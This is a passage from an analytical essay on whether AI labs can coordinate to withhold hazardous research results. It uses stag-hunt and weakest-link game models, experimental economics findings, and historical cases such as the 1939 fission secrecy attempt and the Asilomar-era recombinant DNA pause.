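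That reply is correct about the type of game, but it leaves out how much trust the sides would need. The trust threshold is (1 − q)W/(qD). Let W be 10 and D be 90. When q is 11 per cent, the race is already a stag hunt, yet each side would have to be 90 per cent sure that the other would stop before it stopped too. When q is 20 per cent, the threshold is 44 per cent. Restraint is risk-dominant only when q is above about 18 per cent. The threshold also depends on the harm from losing. If that harm is 30 instead of 10, the threshold at q = 20 per cent is 62 per cent. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to doubt that restraint will happen, but not a reason to doubt that it could last if it did.

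*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) reaches the same classification from a different starting point. The usual case for racing rests on the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that could overwhelm every army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, so the same assumption makes both W and D large.

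Katja Grace, who has questioned the arms-race comparison for years, distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. All the cities are racing, but that does not show that racing benefits them. In an earlier article in Time, she suggested that it might not, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

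One objection is that W could be comparable to D for some leaders. A reader's comment under the post points out that a leader might personally expect superintelligence to make the difference between dying of old age and living indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, objects that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so any treaty would collapse as soon as one side feared a breakout. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma for similar reasons of national rivalry.

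A further objection is that firms may race to build AGI even when they expect a bad outcome. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A firm can be right that AGI would probably be disastrous and still build it, if a rival would otherwise cause the same disaster.

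The post's main model also treats the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state lead. In its model, a state that pauses puts safety first and may still win, while a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The stag hunt is one of four possible outcomes. In a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give a stag hunt between equals if catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

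Suppose catastrophe is twice as bad and one state pulls far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race whatever the leader does. More trust would not help, because the leader is already pausing and the laggard is racing for a better chance of winning, not out of fear that the leader will race.

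### What carries over to publishing

In the race, the large prize W creates both the temptation to build alone and the fear of being left behind. Both are small in publishing, because a lab that publishes a hazardous result gains far less than W, and a lab that stays silent while its rival publishes does not end up under the rival's control.

The condition for a stag hunt still applies in a simpler form. If publication has a probability q of causing a catastrophe that does the lab harm D, then h = qD, and the game is a stag hunt when qD exceeds v1 and v2 is above zero. With gains of 3 and a harm of 1,000, any probability above 0.3 per cent meets the condition. At 3 per cent, h is 30 and each lab needs only 10 per cent trust that the other will withhold. Restraint over potentially catastrophic results should therefore be easier to achieve in publishing than in racing.

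A lab can be in a stag hunt even if publishing alone would help its rivals so much that its v1 is negative. It may want to keep a method secret only while its rivals do, and to claim its share of the credit once one of them has published it. Its v2 is then above zero, so the lab will still withhold only if it trusts its rivals to do the same.

Publishing also differs from building in that a lab that withholds today can publish tomorrow if its rival does. Suppose the slower publisher would still get half of v2. A lab that waits then gets −3.5 instead of −5 when its rival publishes first, and the trust threshold falls from 60 to 43 per cent. Under a strict priority rule, the second publisher gets nothing, so waiting has no such benefit. Journals and employers that give credit for independent discovery would therefore make restraint less risky.

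Grace's distinction applies to publishing hazardous research. If nearly all labs publish a certain kind of hazardous result, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but they may also be in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each lab publishes because it expects the others to.

### How restraint might spread by imitation

The calculations so far assume that each lab works out its best choice. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) assume instead that AI researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better. They simulate a population of 100, sorted at random into small groups. Members who follow a norm give up a fraction c of their endowment. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment with probability r. After comparing payoffs, a researcher may switch to another's strategy, usually the more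 successful one.

The numerical stag hunt is a special case of this model. Suppose a group has two members, both must comply, complying lowers a member's payoff by 3, and the expected loss from failure is 5. If both comply, each loses 3. If both violate, each loses 5. If only one complies, that member loses 8 and the violator loses 5. Adding 3 to every payoff gives the table for labs A and B.

In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, cooperation does better when it requires less sacrifice, when groups are smaller and when people think failure is more likely or more harmful. For many parameter settings, there are two stable states, one where everybody violates the norm and one where some people follow it and others don't. Even then, the population can spend most of its time near universal violation, much as two labs that doubt each other end up choosing the safer bet. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore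 recommend voluntary agreements among small groups, each with few requirements, because a long list is harder to accept than any single item on it.

This advice suits norms such as documenting a dataset, where one group benefits from its own good practice, better than it suits secrecy. Under the weakest-link rule, the relevant group for secrecy is everyone who has the method. The model also shows that cooperation gets harder as the required share of cooperators rises, and secrecy requires everyone in the group to cooperate. The simulations show what would happen if AI researchers imitated one another, but are not evidence that they do. LaCroix and Mohseni cite a study that found ethical codes had virtually no influence on the behaviour of technology professionals.

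### What players do in experiments

Economists have tested two-person stag hunts with real money. For *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) recruited 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students, and paired them anonymously for ten rounds. In his stag hunts, each player got 90 points if both took the risky option and 70 if both played safe. If only one took the risk, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the safe player got 80. The trust thresholds ranged from two thirds to seven eighths, so safe play was risk-dominant in every version.

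Without communication, pairs reached the better outcome only 16 per cent of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. In other sessions, one player in each pair first announced their intended choice in a non-binding written note, and pairs reached the better outcome 86 per cent of the time.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of note. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises, and both players cooperated in 2 per cent of cases. Since the notes were identical, the difference from the stag hunt must come largely from the payoffs. This is the clearest evidence that reassurance works in a stag hunt and fails in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

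The notes succeeded even though the game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that they should be useless in stag hunts like these, because even a player who intends to play safe gains if the other takes the risk, and so has reason to promise cooperation falsely. The same argument applies to labs when v1 is greater than v2, as under the priority rule, because a lab that means to publish gains by persuading its rival to stay silent. If v1 = v2, that lab gains nothing by lying, because its rival's choice doesn't affect its payoff.

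Aumann's argument held up better when Charness reversed the order and had senders choose their move before writing the note. Pairs then reached the better outcome 38 per cent of the time, though results varied widely between groups. By the same logic, a lab's promise to withhold should be more convincing if the lab makes it before deciding what to do with a result than if it has already finished a paper.

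Other experiments found smaller or larger effects. *Communication in Coordination Games*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, compared one-way and two-way messages in a game where the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, as it does for labs A and B. According to Charness, pairs in the later rounds reached the better outcome 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player sent a message and 90 per cent when both did. Charness also reports that when Clark, Kay and Sefton tested two-way messages in a game of Aumann's type, the share of risky choices rose only from 19 to 42 per cent. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, by Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues (2025), again found a positive effect.

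These experiments tested the stag hunt under favourable conditions. The players knew the exact payoffs, only two people had to agree, and a mistake cost them a small amount of money. Labs have to guess what a rival gains by publishing, and that guess determines whether they should believe the rival's promises.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to join them in putting off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new resistance to antibiotics, genes for toxins or DNA from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. By the usual account, laboratories respected the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume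 under safety precautions.

The moratorium stopped experiments, not publications, and the basic technique was already in print. But it resembles a decision to withhold research in that a single careless laboratory could have released a dangerous organism, no matter how cautious the others were.

Some of the restraint did not depend on what others did. Berg had planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but he shelved the experiment well before 1974, after colleagues objected. Competitors had not promised to do the same, so his choice, at least, looks more like a harmony game than a stag hunt.

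The public appeal, by contrast, fits the stag hunt. It named the experiments, asked everyone to stop at once and was signed by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose work had made the technique practical. Competitors could see that the people best placed to get ahead had promised to pause. If everyone paused together, nobody would fall behind. In Britain, the Medical Research Council also told its own scientists to comply, which made breaking the pause less rewarding there whatever others did.

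Scientists would have complied in either game, so their compliance alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. A public breach would have shown this, because others would have followed in a stag hunt but kept waiting in a harmony game. No such breach occurred. The pause was also short, with a meeting planned at its end, so even scientists who doubted their rivals risked only a few months' delay.

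A later episode suggests how much the restraint depended on low stakes. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified under its new safety rules. They blamed confusion about its status, destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Whatever the explanation, the lapse came when being first was worth far more than it had been for most laboratories in 1974. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop together for a time, but it is weak evidence that they would withhold a valuable result indefinitely.

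### Pledges, verification and their limits

The natural remedy in a stag hunt is a conditional pledge: each lab promises to withhold if the other promises the same. If A offers this pledge, B accepts and both keep their word, each gets 0. If B refuses, both publish and get −2. B therefore has reason to accept, and neither lab gains by breaking the promise afterwards. The pledge can work without a penalty if it is credible enough to raise each lab's confidence that the other will withhold above 60 per cent.

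Vague conditions weaken such a pledge. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A rival can't easily tell whether it would qualify. A pledge about a hazardous result would have to specify which details stay secret and what would release each lab from its promise. Release policies tied to rivals' models are meant to do this.

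Verification can give each side the confidence that a promise lacks. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that verification doesn't change the payoffs but makes a breach visible, so each side expects a breach to end the other's restraint. The paper also describes a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in arms control, where inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a state needs for its security. Labs face a similar trade-off, because a lab can't prove that it is withholding a method without revealing that it has one, and that news may help others find it. Inspectors could instead look at a lab's release rules and past decisions, which would reveal less about any single result but more about how the lab is likely to treat the next one.

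A published method cannot be made secret again, so verification helps mainly by showing beforehand that the other lab intends to withhold its work and has procedures that would stop a careless employee from releasing it.

None of this is enough in a one-round prisoner's dilemma like the earlier example, where A would be tempted to publish even with proof that B was withholding. A binding conditional pledge would work there, but to make it binding, someone would have to impose a penalty greater than the 3 that a lab could gain by breaking it, and with that penalty the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

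A lab may not know which game its rival is playing. A rival that stands to gain 8 can make the same pledge as one that stands to gain 3. Lab A's threshold is 60 per cent, so if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that B stands to gain 8, it does better to publish, regardless of what B promises.

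## The weakest link: when the most open lab decides

Lab A has so far had only one rival. If ten labs know the attack method, any one of them can make it public, so whether it stays secret depends on the most open lab. The other nine cannot compensate by being more careful.

### Three rules for combining contributions

Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it, including people who did nothing to provide it, and if one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air is an example. They traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside this one. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people and X is the amount they can all enjoy, the rules are:

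- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with an island that is only as safe as the lowest stretch of its dyke. The best-shot rule applies when there is one important prize and anyone's effort might win it for the whole community. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global problems in the same way. A single country or a small group can supply some global goods alone, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Other goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the combined efforts of all states. A third group, which includes disease eradication, depends on the states that contribute least, because one country that still has smallpox can reinfect the rest.

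Secrecy follows the weakest-link rule because an attacker can read what every lab publishes. Each lab's contribution is the share of the method it withholds. If nine labs withhold everything and the tenth withholds only the training data, only the training data stays secret. Secrecy can even fall below the smallest contribution. If one lab publishes the code and another publishes the data, each has withheld half of the method, but an attacker can combine the published halves.

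Finding a defence is closer to the best-shot rule. Once one lab has worked out how to block the attack and published the fix, a second lab that finds the same fix adds little. (Installing it is another matter, since the operators of each network have to do that for themselves.)

Under the best-shot rule, each lab has an incentive to leave the work to others. Suppose a lab gives up 2 units of payoff to find the fix, and the fix spares every lab a loss of 5. A lab is indifferent between searching and waiting when it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody else will search. With two labs, this happens if each has a 60 per cent chance of searching, and the chance that neither does is 16 per cent. With ten labs, each has just under a 10 per cent chance of searching, and the chance that nobody does rises to 36 per cent.

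A lab cannot leave secrecy to others in this way, because its own publication would expose the method however careful they are. Hirshleifer concluded that communities undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who contributed one after the other, and the results strongly confirmed it. The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free-ride, but a lab may still fear that another lab will publish, and that fear matters a great deal when groups are large and members choose simultaneously.

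### From harmony to stag hunt

Suppose again that publishing is worth 3 to a lab whether or not others publish. In one case, labs A and B have found different attack methods, and each publication lowers both labs' payoffs by 5. In the other, they have found the same method, so the first publication does all the harm. The table shows how the rule affects lab A's payoff.

| | Each publication does new harm | The first publication does all the harm |
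|---|---|---|
| **Both withhold** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A publishes** | −2 | −2 |
| **Only B publishes** | −5 | −5 |
| **Both publish** | −7 | −2 |

Only the last row differs. When each publication does new harm, A gains 3 and loses 5 by publishing, whatever B does, so withholding is dominant and the game is harmony. When the first publication does all the harm, A does better to publish if B does, since it gets −2 instead of −5. This is the stag hunt of the previous section. Both labs value publishing and weigh the damage the same way in the two cases, so the weakest-link rule alone makes A's restraint depend on B's.

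The rule also changes the game for labs that gain 8 from publishing. With separate methods, each gets 8 − 10 = −2 when both publish, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would benefit from an enforceable pact. With a shared method, each gets 8 − 5 = 3 when both publish, so the game is a deadlock.

Real cases often lie between the two columns. If B has published a sketch of the method and A has a working tool, A still does best to withhold the tool, as long as releasing it would cause A more than 3 units of extra harm.

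### Ten labs, or a hundred

Now let n labs have the same method, each with a gain of 3 and a harm of 5, so that the first publication again does all the harm. As with two labs, each does better to withhold only if there is at least a 60 per cent chance that all the others will. That chance now depends on n − 1 other decisions. If the labs decide independently and each withholds with probability p, the condition is

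pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.6.

The next table gives the lowest p that satisfies it, and the same figures for a harm of 30, where the chance that all the others withhold need only be 10 per cent.

| Labs with the method | Trust needed in each, harm of 5 | Trust needed in each, harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 31.6% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 77.4% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 97.7% |

A lab that is 90 per cent confident that each of nine others will withhold sees only a 39 per cent chance that all nine will, and with a harm of 5 it does better to publish. A greater harm makes restraint easier, but in a group of a hundred even a sixfold increase barely lowers the confidence that each lab needs to have in each of the others.

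These figures assume that the labs decide independently. If all ten followed the same funder's rule, they would withhold together or publish together, and 60 per cent confidence in the rule would be enough. A shared rule can therefore help even if it makes no single lab more likely to withhold. Labs in different countries, with different laws and funders, are closer to the independent case.

A lab may also not know what n is. The number includes labs that have told nobody about their result, and it grows as developers of open models catch up.

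### The lab that publishes regardless

One lab with different interests can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose that nine of the ten labs gain 3 by publishing and the tenth gains 8. If the nine withhold, the tenth gets 3 by publishing and 0 by withholding. If any of the nine publishes, the tenth still gets 3 by publishing but −5 by withholding, so it publishes in either case. The nine then get −5 each if they withhold and −2 each if they publish. More trust among the nine would not change this. They would be in the same position if the tenth lab published because it thought the method was harmless.

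The nine could pay the tenth lab to withhold. A payment of just over 3 is enough if it is sure that they will withhold too. The nine have good reason to pay, because if the tenth lab publishes, they lose a total of 45 by continuing to withhold or 18 by publishing too. The tenth lab needs a larger payment if it doubts them, because it might withhold and suffer the harm anyway. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that one of the nine will publish, it needs at least 4.

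Which of the nine would pay is less clear. If they share the cost equally, each pays about a third of a unit to avoid a loss of at least 2. One lab paying alone would spend 3 to avoid a loss of 2, so it would rather publish. Two labs could split the cost and both come out ahead, but each of the nine would prefer two others to do it. The labs can therefore free-ride on each other's payments, though they can't free-ride on secrecy itself.

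A government might be willing to pay alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, suggests that great powers may be a "privileged group" for AI safety. This is the economist Mancur Olson's term for actors with enough resources, and enough to gain, to provide a public good whatever others contribute. If the total damage is again 500, a government that cared about even a small part of it would find 3 well worth paying.

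The campaign against smallpox shows how such payments can work. Success depended on countries that could not eliminate the disease without help. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors contributed $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic contributed $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its investment every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care. The campaign's benefits were more than 400 times its cost, yet it had trouble raising money and nearly failed.

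Paying a lab to keep quiet invites false claims and threats, a problem the smallpox campaign did not have. No country gained by keeping smallpox, so none could credibly threaten to keep it unless paid. A lab that would gain only 3 by publishing, and would gladly withhold if the others did, can claim that it would gain 8. It can also demand far more than 3, since the others would lose at least 18 if it published. If such demands succeed, other labs have a reason to develop hazardous methods to be paid for hiding them. A single payment also leaves the lab able to publish the method a year later, while regular payments would give it a lasting income from holding a hazardous method.

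Some weak links are closer to the smallpox case, where vaccines and expertise helped countries that already wanted to be rid of the disease. A small university group might want to keep a method secret but be unable to afford good computer security. Paying for that security would protect the secret without rewarding a threat.

### What groups do in minimum-effort experiments

Economists study weakest-link problems with an experiment called the minimum-effort game. The best-known version is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes its design and results in detail. Each participant chose a whole number from 1 to 7, called an effort, without talking to the others. A participant earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.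 Each participant therefore earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1, but somebody who chose 7 when another participant chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, so the game is a stag hunt with seven options instead of two. A participant who considers only 7 and 1, and expects others to do the same, should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. That requires a 50 per cent chance of 7 from a single partner, but about 95.5 per cent from each of the other 15 people in a group of 16, if they choose independently.

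In groups of 14 to 16, participants' first choices varied widely, but later choices fell, and by the tenth round 72 per cent were choosing 1. Participants understood the game well enough to choose high numbers when doing so carried no risk. When Van Huyck and his colleagues made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 in the first round and 96 per cent did so by the fifth. When the researchers restored the cost, 84 per cent of participants were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

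Pairs did much better. When the same two people played together throughout, 90 per cent of participants reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. Weber collected results from several such studies in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). The table shows how many groups had a lowest effort of 7 or 1 in the fifth round.

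| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Groups of three did much worse than pairs, which is a problem for secrecy because more than two labs will often think of the same hazardous result. The weakest-link rule gives people little reason to free-ride, as Hirshleifer argued, but large groups still failed because each person doubted that so many others would all do their part.

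Weber also tested whether large groups could keep effort high if they started small and grew slowly. He started with pairs, let them settle on a high effort and then added people, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round. When these groups reached twelve members, three still had a lowest effort of 7, three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. In three other sessions, newcomers knew nothing of the group's record, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. All five groups that started with twelve members also fell to 1, though some took longer. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, found that slow growth also preserves cooperation better than fast growth in a game where people make voluntary contributions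 to a common good.

Letting people choose their partners worked even better. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, had groups of 8 and 24 play for 30 rounds. In some groups, two people interacted only if both agreed to, and each person's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners and on how many partners they had. With this choice, nine of the ten groups of 8 reached a lowest effort of 7 within ten rounds. In the groups of 24, at least 98.6 per cent of participants chose 7 from the ninth round until the last, when a few dropped out. Without a choice of partners, the lowest effort in groups of 24 was 1 in every round.

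Exclusion explains the difference. Participants cut the connection to their lowest-effort partner 38.5 per cent of the time. About 72 per cent of those cut off in this way then increased their effort, and their partners usually took them back. Cutting someone off reduced the excluder's immediate earnings in slightly more than half of cases.

Labs could copy these remedies only in part. People waiting to join one of Weber's groups could not lower its minimum, and neither could people excluded by Riedl's participants, but a lab outside a pact can still publish a method it already has. Growing slowly and choosing partners carefully would work better before a discovery, when a lab decides whom to work with and who will see the results. After a discovery, other labs can punish a lab that publishes by excluding it, but this does not keep the method secret.

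Money helps too. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, had four people play the employees of a firm whose output depended on the lowest effort. With a small bonus for output, most firms fell to the lowest effort level. Raising the bonus brought many of them back up, and a small increase worked as well as a big one. When Brandts and Cooper later reduced the bonus, effort mostly stayed high. They think the increase worked mainly as a signal, because everyone knew the others had seen it too. Simply restarting the game did not have this effect.

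By analogy, a funder might need to reward restraint for only a few years, until labs expected it of one another. But the experimental firms could recover because each round started over, while labs could at best start over with their next hazardous result.

Researchers disagree about how pessimistic to be about large groups. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, surveyed the experiments and found that several teams had replicated the original collapse. But they concluded that failure is likely to be the exception, in experiments and outside them, because it becomes less common when players lose less from a mistake, when the good outcome is more attractive, or when players have more rounds to experiment. For AI labs, a more dangerous method makes joint secrecy more attractive by comparison. The other two conditions are hard to meet, because labs cannot experiment with openness and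 then return to secrecy.

### Fission research in 1939

Physicists faced a real weakest-link problem on the eve of the Second World War. In January 1939 they learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how a few scientists tried to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether a chain reaction was possible.

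Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote on 2 February to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard said he might soon cable to propose that nobody publish on the subject. Two days later, Enrico Fermi of Columbia University wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

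Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but at Szilard's urging they asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea and agreed only because most of the group wanted it. After the French report, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

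On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Eugene Wigner, another organiser, reasoned like a player in a stag hunt when he told a British colleague that the Americans were willing but knew they might lose out if scientists elsewhere published.

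The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", then said they would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). By then the Columbia group had given up and released its own papers. Within weeks, physicists in Germany had written to two government ministries about uranium, and Britain had begun official research.

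The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single American paper that appeared before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found several reasons. A mistaken news story had led the French to think the Americans were already publishing the essential facts. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. They feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and Joliot disliked secrecy on principle.

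Some of these reasons concern trust, and others suggest the French might have published even if they had trusted everyone. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have made the plan more plausible to them, which suggests trust mattered. The Columbia group's behaviour is easier to classify, because it held back its papers while others might do the same and released them when one team would not. Only Szilard wanted to keep withholding. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to join, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read theirs.

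### The American arrangement of 1940

The war led scientists in France, Britain and Germany to keep fission research to themselves from September 1939, which left the United States as one of the few places where physicists still published it. Szilard withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also wrote to a government official to propose a kind of side payment, in which young physicists without a reputation would get extra salary if they gave up publication, but the government did nothing.

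In June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists on the first step towards making plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. The two had not realised that their work was relevant to a bomb. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a plan he was already pursuing through the National Research Council. Editors would send papers on fission to a committee, which would decide whether they could appear. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging their authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The scheme was voluntary, and according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* it was very successful and still nominally in force in June 1945.

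With German troops overrunning France, the harm from publication looked much greater than it had at the time of Szilard's first attempt. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". Hirshleifer argued more generally that in a disaster, a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The weakest-link rule then applies, which helps explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

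Authors also had less to lose, because the promise of dated publication protected their claim to have been first. The request came through an established scientific body rather than from a few refugees. Above all, fewer people had to cooperate, because nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. An author no longer had to guess what every other laboratory would do.

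The earlier model shows roughly how much such changes can matter. Suppose the promise of later credit halves the gain from immediate publication, from 3 to 1.5, and the war doubles the harm, from 5 to 10. The chance that all the others withhold then needs to be only 15 per cent, instead of 60, for a laboratory to do better by withholding. With ten independent laboratories, the trust needed in each falls from 94.5 to 81 per cent. If three editors facing these new stakes decide for everyone, each needs only 39 per cent confidence in each of the other two.

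The arrangement came too late to hide the basic facts of fission, but it protected results that few people had. Early in 1940, Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon incorrectly, abandoned it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Keeping the figure secret depended on the one team that had the right number, rather than on every physics laboratory in the world.

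It also helped that the participants wanted to keep results from a common enemy and could go on sharing them privately with one another. As most American physicists went into war work, the committee had few papers left to judge. Withholding a paper only delayed its authors' credit, and APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld work.

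An AI lab can post a paper or a model's weights online without going through an editor like Tate, so a voluntary scheme like Breit's would need the consent of the labs or of the websites that host their work. It would also have to include labs in rival countries, which Breit's committee never had to persuade.

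## Disagreement about what is dangerous

In the models so far, the labs agree on how much harm publication would do. Suppose instead that the ten labs with the attack method care only about the public good, and each must judge for itself whether publication would help defenders more than criminals. In fact, it would help criminals more. If nine labs recognize this and the tenth does not, the tenth will publish the method.

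Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a harmful act to happen when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it and each may misjudge it. In one of their imaginary cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. In a real case from 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. His decision was enough to cause harm, even though many other people could have done the same and had not.

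### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose each of N labs has a probability p of wrongly thinking publication safe, and the labs' errors are independent. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 5 per cent, this chance is 5 per cent for one lab, about 40 per cent for ten and about 92 per cent for fifty. It rises with the number of labs even though each lab is equally careful.

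The value of p depends on how harmful the result is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| True value of publication | One lab publishes | At least one of 10 publishes | At least one of 50 publishes |
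|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 6.5% |

The curse is therefore strongest for results that are only somewhat harmful, and weak when the harm is obvious. But people may make larger errors about the worst dangers. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on models and differ widely. If errors are three times as large, a result with a value of −3 is as likely to get out as a result with a value of −1 is in the table.

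### Why penalties and promises don't help

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma publishes because it gains by doing so, and a lab in a stag hunt may publish because it doubts that the others will stay silent. A lab that mistakes a dangerous result for a safe one would publish even if it were certain that every other lab would stay silent, because it thinks they are keeping something useful from defenders. It can promise in good faith to withhold dangerous results and then publish this one. A penalty for publishing dangerous results would not deter it either, because it does not think the result is dangerous. A penalty for publishing anything in the field might deter it, but would also deter labs with useful results.

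Honest mistakes can also undermine a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a gain of 3 and a harm of 5, a lab does better to withhold only if there is at least a 60 per cent chance that all the others will. If each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that they all withhold is 63 per cent with nine others but just under 60 per cent with ten. In a group of eleven, even the labs that judge correctly would do better to publish, however much they trust one another's intentions.

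Pooling judgements helps. If three labs each have a 5 per cent chance of error and act alone, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake is 14 per cent. If they take a majority vote, at least two must be wrong, and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. The improvement depends on their errors being independent.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They describe three ways to put it into practice.

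One option is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be difficult for labs because they may not know who else has the result. A lab that describes a hazardous method to ask for opinions also spreads it. And people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree.

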